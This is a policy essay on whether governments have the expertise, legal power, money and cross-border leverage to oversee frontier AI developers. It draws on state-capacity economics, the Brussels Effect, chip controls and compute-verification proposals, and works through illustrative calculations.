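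Supervisors also need to be able to punish an auditor without shutting down the whole audit system. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors found in 2005 that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled with the firm instead of putting it on trial, partly because they feared losing another. If only two or three organisations can audit a frontier developer, a state will hesitate to ban one. The state could train replacements or keep enough testers of its own to take over temporarily.

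OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models itself and certify outside assessors. It also calls for CAISI to get faster hiring and access to classified computers. Under OpenAI's plan, however, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from a slow bureaucracy, but developers would also face fewer completed tests whenever Congress underfunded CAISI.

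### If more firms reach the frontier

More companies may come to build frontier AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what would happen if enlarging pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, no longer improved models much. The leaders' huge stocks of chips would then matter less, and more companies might catch up, though he allows that the leaders could stay ahead by finding new uses for their computing power.

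Enforcement would be harder if there were more companies to regulate. Suppose a regulator can carry out 12 thorough inspections a year, and each one catches any company that has skipped a safety test. It could inspect six companies twice each, but if it chose at random from 60, each would have only a one-in-five chance of inspection. In the earlier example, a €600 million fine deterred a developer only if the chance of being caught and fined in full was above one in three. With the same sums at stake, the fine would no longer be a deterrent if there were more than 36 companies.

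The state would probably gain autonomy, though. If a regulator suspends one supplier, a ministry that divides its work equally among three loses a third of its service, while one that divides it equally among 20 loses 5%. Sixty companies would also find it harder than three to agree on what to lobby for. More competition could therefore weaken both of Lindvall and Teorell's arrows.

Caputo suggests three ways to cope. Regulators could monitor the main technical routes to better models instead of every company, and assess similar models as a group. They could look for a new bottleneck, such as scarce training data, or create one. Or they could hire more staff and build their own expertise. He warns that an artificial bottleneck would limit useful development and protect incumbents from competition. Stigler thought industries tried to obtain this kind of regulation. Extra capacity is also risky,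 because a government that can closely monitor everyone's use of AI can abuse that power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers won't be enough if much smaller companies can build models that help people make biological weapons. A second set of company rules might work while developers were still few enough to manage. After that, governments might consider restricting who can possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. Since the best defences would probably rely on frontier models, governments would still depend on the companies that build them.

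## Can a state build capacity as fast as the industry changes?

A government has to pay for specialists, courts and records before it knows how badly it will need them. Voters notice the cost at once but may not notice the main benefit of good oversight, which is preventing accidents. Economists have studied when governments make this kind of investment, mostly in tax offices and courts.

### Paying in advance

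In *The origins of state capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) model a country with two groups of citizens over two periods. The group in power during the first period can spend its revenue immediately or invest some of it in capacity for the second. Fiscal capacity is the highest tax rate the state can enforce before people move their earnings into the informal economy. Legal capacity is the largest share of a defaulting borrower's collateral that the courts can recover for the lender.

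The second period may bring a war or some other need that both groups share. If the need is serious enough, whoever is in power spends the revenue on it. Otherwise the ruling group taxes the other group and keeps the money. In simplified notation, an extra pound of future revenue is worth this much to today's rulers:

value = p × V + (1 − p) × (k − w) × d

- p is the probability of a serious common need.
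- V is the average value of a pound spent on that need.
- k is the probability that today's rulers keep power.
- w is roughly their group's share of the country's productive wealth.
- d is how much more rulers care about their own group than about the other.

Suppose V is 3, w is 0.5 and d is 1. If the probability of war is 50%, the value is 1.7 for rulers with a 90% chance of keeping power and 1.4 for rulers with a 30% chance. If the probability of war is only 10%, the values are 0.66 and 0.12. Insecure rulers still invest when the threat is large, because even their opponents would spend the money on defence, but when it is small, investing would mostly help their opponents to tax them. A crisis in the first period discourages investment, because the government needs its money immediately.

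A state's capacity to tax and its capacity to run courts reinforce each other. If better courts raise national income from £100 billion to £110 billion, a state that can tax 20% of income gains £2 billion in revenue, but one that can tax 40% gains £4 billion. The second state therefore has more reason to improve its courts, and the extra income gives it more reason to strengthen its tax office.

A government deciding whether to fund an AI testing body faces a similar choice. A cyberattack on hospitals would hurt supporters of every party, so p and V may be high enough for a government to invest even if it expects to lose the next election. Britain fits this pattern, since a Conservative government created AISI in 2023 and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In the United States, d looks larger. The administration forced out CAISI's director because he had worked for Anthropic,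 so it may well worry about what its opponents would do with a powerful AI regulator.

Several of the model's assumptions fail here:

- Governments in the model can buy capacity at a known price, but CAISI's pay rules limit what its money can buy.
- They always use all their legal capacity, because idle courts would shrink the income they tax. The Trump administration left capacity idle when it stopped CAISI from publishing its findings.
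- Better courts raise incomes, but testing an AI model may not. Testing skill and legal power do still reinforce each other. A testing body may be closer to what Besley, Persson and Dann, in *Pillars of Prosperity*, call collective capacity, roughly the ability to provide public services.
- New capacity is ready when the second period begins, whereas a real testing body may still be recruiting when an attack comes.
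- Capacity never wears out. Besley and Persson note that allowing for wear would complicate the algebra without changing their main conclusions. That is reasonable for a court building, but much less so for knowledge of AI models.

### War, rivalry and AI

The idea that threats make governments invest has a long history. Tilly (1985) claimed in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that in Europe, "war makes states." Rulers built tax offices to pay for their wars and ended up with the institutions of a modern state, including courts and police, without intending to create one.

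Tilly suggested that the more costly an activity was, the more organisation it left behind. Prussia had few people and wanted an army to match its larger neighbours', so it built an immense bureaucracy. England had a rich, commercial economy that it could tax with a much smaller bureaucracy. Wars also raised taxes, which rarely fell back afterwards. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. The effect wasn't automatic, though, since Britain abolished its income tax in 1816 and didn't restore it until 1842.

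Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, applies the broader idea behind Tilly's argument to the race for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can develop with its own infrastructure, data and workers. He compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official speeches, strategies and new institutions since 2017, and rates each country on four kinds of state capacity. He finds that governments invest more in state capacity when their leaders see sharper international competition.

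| | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Informational | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Wang chose four countries that had all increased their capacity and looked for a cause they shared. Without a country that faced the same rivalry but didn't increase its capacity, this method can't show that rivalry was the cause. The contrast with Brazil helps a little, because Brazil has no close rival and scores lowest on three of the four measures. But Wang uses official statements as evidence both of how leaders see the competition and of what they are building, so the two are likely to agree to some extent. Wang also counts Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, towards the American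 government's ability to raise resources, although OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX are carrying it out.

Most of the capacity Wang describes is for promoting AI, including research funding, computing centres, training schemes and restrictions on selling chips to China. A few of his examples concern oversight, such as INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI models, and AI Verify, Singapore's testing initiative. A country could therefore score well on his ratings without being able to make a developer do anything.

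Rivalry can still produce oversight tools as a by-product, much as wars produced tax offices in Tilly's account. The Commerce Department used "is informed" letters against chip sales to China before it used one to stop Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. But American officials also cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate, and their spending plans suggest that this second effect is stronger. For 2027 the administration asked for about 1,700 times as much money for government-owned AI infrastructure as for CAISI.

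Another part of Tilly's argument explains why AI rivalry may build less state capacity than war did. European states that neglected war tended to disappear, but neglecting AI safety does not expose a country to conquest. Tilly also observed that twentieth-century governments could get weapons from a foreign power without building the institutions once needed to produce them. Similarly, a government can buy AI models from an American company and use them without learning how to test them.

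### Months and years

Even a government that wants to build oversight may be too slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts on European AI policy over several rounds, and 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years.

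METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a doubling time of just over four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. New model versions appear about as often. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

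| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 12 weeks |
| Doubling of task length, on AISI's estimate | 4 months |
| Filling a US federal post | 100 days |
| Getting a US top-secret clearance, early 2025 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53, introduction to signature | 9 months |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 9 months |
| A typical international standard | 3 years |
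| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to fines for general-purpose models | 5 years and 3 months |

If a specialist had to wait 100 days for a post and then eight months for a clearance, the length of task that models could complete would increase more than sixfold during the wait. Governments can shorten the delay by starting security checks early or giving new staff work that isn't secret. As models complete longer tasks, existing tests become too easy, although a sixfold increase in task length doesn't make a model six times harder to test. METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer demanding enough.

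The table also shows that legislators can move faster than the EU did on the AI Act. California passed SB 53 within a year, although it had spent much of the previous year on the vetoed SB 1047. The EU wrote its code of practice in nine months because it only had to set out how developers could comply with the existing AI Act.

AISI is the best evidence that a state can build expertise quickly. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on AI models with £100 million of initial funding, modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The taskforce became AISI that November, and by May 2024 the institute had published test results for five models. A government that started with almost no specialists had produced useful technical work within 13 months. It had help from a capable civil service, a prime minister who cared about the project and a large pool of researchers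 in London.

AISI could also move quickly because it didn't need a new law, whereas the European Union spent years acquiring legal powers over developers. Britain's example is therefore strong evidence that a state can acquire expertise quickly, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a state can acquire legal powers.

### The cost of standing still

Expertise is also easier to build than to keep up to date. Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2013), in *Weak states and steady states*, extend the earlier model to an unlimited number of periods. Weak states emerge in it when rulers favour their own group and power changes hands often. In a 2010 draft, Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson let fiscal capacity lose a fixed share of its value every period, so the government has to spend

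spending = c × (next period's capacity − (1 − δ) × current capacity)

where c is the cost of a unit of capacity and δ is the share lost. If the government only wants to keep its current capacity, this becomes c × δ × capacity.

The same calculation works for an AI testing body. Suppose it would cost £60 million to replace the body's expertise and £40 million to replace its information, such as test results and knowledge of how each company's models work. Suppose also, as illustrative rates, that expertise loses 30% of its value a year as people leave and methods become outdated, while information loses 60% because results for one model apply less and less to its successors.

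| | Replacement value | Yearly loss | Yearly cost of standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | £60 million | 30% | £18 million |
| Information | £40 million | 60% | £24 million |
| Total | £100 million | | £42 million |

The body needs £42 million a year to stay as capable as it is. If the job also grew by 20% a year, it would need £62 million. If the government stopped investing, about £36 million of the original £100 million would be left after two years. Much of this loss would be hard to see in official figures, because the body could still have most of its staff and all of its old reports.

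A new body on a constant budget grows quickly at first because it has little capacity to lose. If the government spent £42 million a year from the start, in the proportions shown in the table, capacity would rise by £42 million in the first year, £22 million in the second and £13 million in the third. Total capacity would approach £100 million but never pass it. AISI's rapid start is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can keep growing.

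The cost of upkeep also matters to people who want governments to prepare before they regulate. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are clear may be too late. They want it to collect information, protect whistleblowers and develop its ability to test models, while avoiding heavy restrictions for now. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Their proposal responds to David Collingridge's 1980 observation that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

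In the example, building the body for £100 million and maintaining it for five years would cost £310 million. If having it ready would prevent £5 billion of damage in an emergency, it would be worth the money if the chance of that emergency was above 6.2%. Winter and Bullock go further and argue that almost anything a government can do to improve the outcome even slightly would be worth its cost. That is too strong, because it would justify an expensive testing body that hardly reduced the damage. Their basic case still holds when upkeep is included, but a government has to maintain the capacity until it's needed.

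### Principles instead of detailed rules

One way to cope with fast change is to write laws that don't need constant revision. A detailed rule might require developers to run a particular test for cyberattack skills, while a principle might require their models to be safe and secure. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, supervising closely how companies apply them, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. Rules are easier to enforce and more predictable for companies, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

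Principles require more of the regulator than rules do. An inspector enforcing the rule only has to check that the developer ran the right test properly, while one enforcing the principle has to judge whether the developer chose a good test, whether the result is reassuring and whether the safeguards are strong enough. This is why Schuett and colleagues also call on governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently.

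Their recommendation assumes that regulators have limited expertise but are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since it's easier to find faults in a safety plan than to write a good one for every company, but it becomes less plausible as the regulator's expertise falls. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a related worry, using the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between knowing enough to talk credibly with specialists and being able to do their work. AI regulators mostly have the first kind of expertise, which becomes less useful as the systems get harder to understand. A regulator with only this kind may accept a plan because it sounds right.

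The small number of frontier developers reduces the staff time needed to regulate by principle. Suppose a detailed rule takes 300 days of staff time to write, lasts six months and requires 20 days of checking per model. A principle needs no rewriting but requires 80 days of checking per model. The rule takes 600 days a year plus 20 per model, so the two require equal time at ten models a year. Below that, the principle takes less time, provided the regulator can find people able to make the judgements.

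A law can also combine broad principles with detailed rules. The AI Act sets broad duties for models that pose systemic risks, and the code of practice adds detail that is easier to revise. The Commission can change the Act's computing threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or member governments can object. Winter and Bullock recommend definitions that can be updated this way. Companies would still need some warning of how officials interpret a principle, or they could face another surprise like the American order of June 2026.

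### AI tools for the regulator

A regulator can also use AI to do more with the staff it has. AISI already automates much of its testing and in 2024 released Inspect, free software that lets researchers run the same tests on many models. Regulators could use similar tools to read incident reports or search developers' records, as OpenAI did with its own models after the summer's break-ins.

Suppose a regulator has a million records, 100 of which describe serious incidents, and an inspector needs six minutes to read each record. Reading them all would take 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of one person's work. An AI tool that found 90% of the incidents and wrongly flagged 1% of the other records would leave about 10,000 records to check, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. The tool would miss ten incidents, but without it the regulator could read only a small sample and would miss nearly all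 100.

If a regulator's AI tools improve along with the models it oversees, part of its capacity grows without new staff. This possibility weakens the claim in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that overseers' capacity stays roughly constant while AI advances. People still have to check the tools' work. The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025, and some employees told CNN that it had cited studies that didn't exist.

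Elsa reportedly runs on Anthropic's Claude. That creates no direct conflict for a drug regulator, but an AI regulator using Claude would be relying on a company it oversees. Anthropic could raise Claude's price or withdraw it. Unless the regulator ran the model on its own secure computers, its questions might also reveal to Anthropic what it was investigating. Claude might also be bad at noticing mistakes that it tends to make.

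A regulator could avoid some of this dependence by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. The regulator could also use one company's model to check another's, though models trained in similar ways may miss the same things. It can test either tool by hiding known incidents among the records and counting how many the tool finds. Its staff would have to understand the incidents well enough to create convincing examples, so the regulator would still need some of the expertise the tool was supposed to replace.

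## What can a state do about developers outside its borders?

Infrastructural power, as Mann defined it, stops at a state's borders. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and most other frontier developers are in the United States or China. A government elsewhere can't search their offices or arrest their directors, so the companies will follow its orders only if they have some other reason to.

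### How a market becomes influence

Large countries have an obvious advantage, because foreign companies want to sell to them. Many political scientists therefore explained influence over international rules by the size of each country's market. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, argue that a large market gives a government only potential influence. To use it, the government needs regulatory capacity, which they define as the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules for its own market. They divide this into three parts:

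- Expertise, which comes from trained staff, adequate budgets and experience.
- Coherence, meaning that one body clearly speaks for the jurisdiction and doesn't have to compete with rival agencies.
- Power to sanction, through fines, public criticism or exclusion from the market.

Foreign developers comply with a state's rules if they expect resisting to cost more than complying. An unlikely punishment deters little, as with the EU's fines, so a smaller market can deter more than a larger one if its regulator is more likely to act. Suppose exclusion from one market would cost a company €1 billion, but there is only a 5% chance that the regulator would notice a violation and act. The expected loss is €50 million. If exclusion from a smaller market would cost €200 million and the chance is 50%, the expected loss is €100 million.

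Bach and Newman multiply the three parts of capacity, which are expertise, coherence and sanctions, so a zero for any of them means no capacity. With invented scores out of 1, a body like AISI might have 0.9 for expertise, 0.8 for coherence and 0.1 for sanctions, giving a capacity of 0.07. A body like the AI Office, with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, would have a capacity of 0.24 despite having less expertise and coherence.

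The evidence comes from two fields in which American and European rules differed. In 1980, only 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, which is trading shares on confidential information. By 1998, 83 of 97 did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had pushed for these bans after Swiss bank secrecy obstructed two of its largest cases. It publicly considered excluding foreign traders who wouldn't waive their privileges under foreign law, then offered other governments agreements to share information. Yet between 1983 and 1991, the period when this campaign began, American stock markets went from almost five times the size of Europe's main markets to less than twice their size. Europe started winning concessions around 2000, when relative market size was barely changing but European countries had created independent regulators and a committee to coordinate them.

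Europe led on privacy although it had only about 13% of the world's online consumer sales in 2000, against 73% for the United States. A 1995 directive let European regulators block transfers of personal data to countries with weak privacy laws, and more than 20 countries outside the EU adopted similar laws. But American officials could stop flights from countries that refused to share airlines' passenger records, and the EU agreed to hand over some of the data.

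The passenger dispute is especially good evidence because the balance of influence shifted when the power to sanction did, while the two markets stayed much the same. The spread of privacy laws is weaker evidence because several of the countries that adopted them, including Hungary and Poland, were preparing to join the EU and would have had to accept its rules anyway.

### The Brussels Effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU sets standards for much of the world without negotiating treaties. In the de facto form of the effect, companies may apply EU rules everywhere because a single product is cheaper to make. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules, often because companies that already follow them want their local competitors to do the same. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect to occur.

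| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| A large market | Yes, about 450 million consumers |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly: strong legal powers but few testers |
| Willingness to make strict rules | Partly: the AI Act is strict, but the EU has postponed some of it |
| A target that can't move away | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for training |
| One product for every market | Yes for the basic model, no for features, safeguards and release dates |

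A developer that wants to sell to European consumers has to follow the AI Act wherever it is based, because those consumers won't leave Europe to avoid the law. But a developer can train a model without selling anything in Europe, and an accident during training may still harm Europeans.

Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so an EU rule about how developers train a model would probably affect the version Americans use too. Switching off one feature for European users, or launching it there later, costs much less. EU law is therefore likely to influence some parts of a product outside Europe and not others. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, before the AI Act passed, and Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts only a limited Brussels Effect.

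Developers have delayed or withheld models in the EU and UK. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compares releases there with those in the United States. According to Euronews (2026), at least 11% of releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, and Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

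Figueiredo (2026) reports that in a study of 375 models, most of the regulatory delays came from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules on these models. Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but had fewer delays, so the text of the law can't fully explain them. A delay may also mean that regulation is working, if the company spends the time fixing the problem.

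These figures are not evidence that developers are abandoning Europe. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or Britain, although companies gave some powerful models only to selected partners. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

A company can also hold back part of a product while selling the rest, and AI developers can do this with a risky feature. In June 2026 Apple said it would delay its new Siri AI assistant in the EU (PhoneArena, *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*). Apple had asked to be exempt for at least 18 months from a duty to let competing assistants work with its devices, and the Commission refused. Nearly 27% of Apple's sales come from Europe, so leaving would hurt the company badly, but it could still sell iPhones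 there without the assistant.

### When the market is small

Singapore has excellent officials, but the EU's economy is about 35 times larger. Suppose complying with a safety rule costs a developer €20 million, and the developer earns €700 million a year in the EU and €20 million in Singapore. It would comply in the EU, but in Singapore the cost would equal a year's earnings, and the developer might leave. Better officials could lower that cost, but they couldn't make the market much bigger.

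Guatemala has neither a large market nor a highly capable administration. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that local companies selling to Europe will adopt EU AI standards, then lobby their government to impose them on competitors. Guatemala would need to spend heavily on staff and technology to carry out rules it had little part in writing.

European rules can also reach companies through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, points out that a European client may demand information from a supplier to meet its own obligations, even if the Act doesn't apply to the supplier. These rules give Brussels some influence over companies in Africa and Guatemala, but they don't give regulators there any power over OpenAI.

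### Chips and government contracts

A country without a large market may still control something developers need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China.

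The Netherlands would find it much harder to use ASML against one AI developer. ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers, not to developers such as OpenAI, and those manufacturers also supply companies that make phones and cars. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the developer might not notice a shortage for a year or more. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go. Dutch power over ASML is therefore better suited to agreements between states than to punishing a company that skipped a safety test.

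Governments also buy AI from foreign developers for their public services. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that these services could become private black boxes. A contract could require the developer to report any break-in within 72 hours and let officials inspect records of how the system behaved. A government that spends €50 million a year with a developer whose annual revenue is €20 billion provides only 0.25% of that revenue, so it can't expect much say over how the developer trains its next model. But prompt reporting requires little of the developer, and a small customer may get it just by asking before it signs.

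### Influence without jurisdiction

AISI offers skilled testing, which American companies want from a foreign government. Britain has some hold over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but no such hold over Anthropic. Yet in May 2026, AISI was still the only European authority that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had met with the company four or five times without getting access. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act for another three months, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of expertise than of any weakness in the law.

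OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but a spokesman couldn't say whether the AI Office, its parent department or the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would receive it. Bach and Newman warn about this kind of incoherence. ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September, three months after the company's selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

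AISI has succeeded with almost no power to sanction, which fits poorly with Bach and Newman's theory that a regulator's influence depends on its expertise multiplied by that power. However, their theory explains how one jurisdiction makes others change their rules against their will, while AISI mostly gets companies to do things that also help the companies, such as fixing a flaw before release.

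AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. As written, the American order of June 2026 would have applied to AISI's British staff too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests the order may have pushed other countries to consider Chinese models they can run themselves.

Other countries could specialise in tests that American companies do badly. A model's safeguards may work less well in languages that were rare in its training data, and Singapore's AI safety institute has led joint tests in several languages. A developer has more reason to cooperate with a foreign institute if it can't easily get the same knowledge at home.

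### Can anyone check what happens abroad?

Koonin (2026), in the Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development*, argues that no government can control frontier development beyond its borders, because it can't verify what others are doing. Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, weigh its material and detect a test explosion. But AI developers use chips that are on general sale, and an outsider can't distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model from running a weather forecast on the same kind of computers. Anyone can copy the finished model in seconds, and much of the knowledge needed to build one is public.

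Koonin adds that governments would have strong reasons to cheat on a treaty, since AI brings military and economic advantages. He also doesn't think that supervising AI companies the way governments supervise banks would solve the problem. A bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, so it can't easily escape its supervisor, but an AI company could move abroad or release its model openly. He would still require developers in the United States to keep detailed safety records for the government, and he favours narrow international agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons.

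The strongest reply is that frontier training is much easier to see than his example suggests. A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. About 2,000 modern chips could do the work in three months. Belfield thinks a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations, more than 30,000 times as many. It would need tens of millions of chips and around 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. A company would struggle to hide that or move it abroad.

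*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into locating computers, checking that known ones aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. For the second task, Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

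*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends several overlapping methods for finding hidden data centres, including inspections, suppliers' records and infrared satellite images. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a data centre and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. A government that built underground might defeat several methods at once, so the combined chance could be lower.

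Developers could also spread training over many small sites that inspectors would have trouble finding, though whistleblowers and chip ownership records might still expose the project. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if such training became practical or if better methods greatly reduced the computing needed. Smaller models can also be dangerous. His reply to Koonin's claim that there is nothing to inspect therefore works well only for the largest projects.

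Detecting cheating is also easier than stopping it. Belfield suggests that only countries with certified oversight should be allowed to import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to comply. That incentive would be weaker for a country that could make its own chips. The United States and China would also need officials who could run such a scheme together. Asia Society finds that agencies in both countries either understand frontier models or have authority over them, but rarely both. In 2024, diplomats and national security generalists ran the two countries' first official talks on AI, which did not continue under the next US administration.

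### Models that anyone can download

Koonin's warning that a company could release its model openly is harder to answer. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about 19 minutes and keep them even if the developer later went out of business.

This weakens a foreign government's hold in several ways:

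- Market access: The government can order the developer to withdraw the model, but it can't recall private copies. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that process images gave no rights to people based in the EU, which discouraged law-abiding companies but couldn't stop anyone who ignored it.
- Chips: Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls can slow the next model but do little about the last one.
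- Government contracts: If a ministry runs a free model on its own computers, the developer may earn nothing from it and has no contract to lose.
- Testing: Anyone can test an open model without permission, which helps countries that American companies ignore. But if testers find a dangerous ability, the developer can't fix every copy, and users can remove the safeguards.
- Verification: Inspectors might still detect the training run, but they can't keep track of everyone who has the finished model.

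A state gains some independence by running a model on its own computers, because no foreign company or government can then switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable worldwide in June. The state can also regulate whoever uses the model on its territory. Guatemala can forbid a hospital in Guatemala City to use a Chinese developer's open model for diagnosis, even though it can't make the developer withdraw the model.

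## Which dimensions matter most?

No government has everything it needs to oversee frontier AI. The United States has money and most of the companies, the EU has a statute, and Britain has skilled testers. What each should acquire next depends partly on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

### How resources combine

Lindvall and Teorell compare a state to a machine that turns revenue, human capital and information into power. Economists describe factories in much the same way, with a production function that shows how much output a given mix of inputs will yield. The best-known example, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published in 1928, multiplies the inputs. Applied to a state, it would be

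capacity = money^a × staff^b × information^c

where a, b and c are the weights of the three resources. If each weight is one third, the result is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of money × staff × information.

Two hypothetical states each score between 0 and 1 on each resource. State A scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information. State B scores 0.5 for money, 0.6 for staff and 0.6 for information.

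| Rule | State A | State B | A with information raised to 0.2 | A with money raised to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Under the ordinary average, A scores higher than B, and a small increase in money raises A's score as much as the same increase in information. Caperna (2023), in *Step 6 Aggregation methods*, a European Commission training course, calls this perfect substitutability, because a surplus in one component fully makes up for a shortage in another. Under the geometric mean, B scores higher, and A gains much more from improving its information than from adding money. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from the ordinary average to the geometric mean in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health or schooling.

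Lindvall and Teorell favour multiplication because they think a state's score should depend mainly on its weakest link. But multiplication guarantees this only when a resource is at zero. Above zero, and with equal weights, a state that loses half its information can restore its score by doubling its money. A weakest-link rule would take the minimum instead, so a state whose weakest resource is information would gain nothing from more money until its information improved.

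AI oversight probably falls somewhere between the two rules. A regulator can replace some staff with software that reads incident reports, or pay contractors to run tests. But if a developer refuses to hand over a model, a bigger budget won't let anyone test it. Nobody has estimated the right formula from data, and there are still too few AI oversight bodies to do so reliably.

Under the geometric mean, the value of a small improvement in a dimension is inversely proportional to the state's current score on it. State A scores 0.9 on money and 0.1 on information, so a small gain in information is worth nine times as much as the same gain in money. Information is therefore the better purchase unless it costs more than nine times as much. The dimension that matters most varies from state to state, depending on what the state lacks and how much each improvement costs. Time also matters because,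 as Lindvall and Teorell point out, a state has to build a good administration over years.

Their formula also leaves out legal power and independence. A regulator could therefore score well on all three resources but lack the legal power to stop a release, or be too close to the industry to use that power.

### Four rival answers

IFP argues that policymakers need an expert team inside government, because companies keep much of what they know secret and the rest circulates mainly among specialists. Its best evidence is the federal government's reaction to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos. More experts might have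 given the government earlier warning, but hiring them wouldn't necessarily have gotten the agency access.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) extends the argument to the agencies that already regulate most of the economy, and says they need more AI specialists of their own. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote that talent would be a new oversight body's scarcest resource once it had access to models. Two of the three know the problem from working in government, Vinh Nguyen as chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi as chief AI adviser at NIST.

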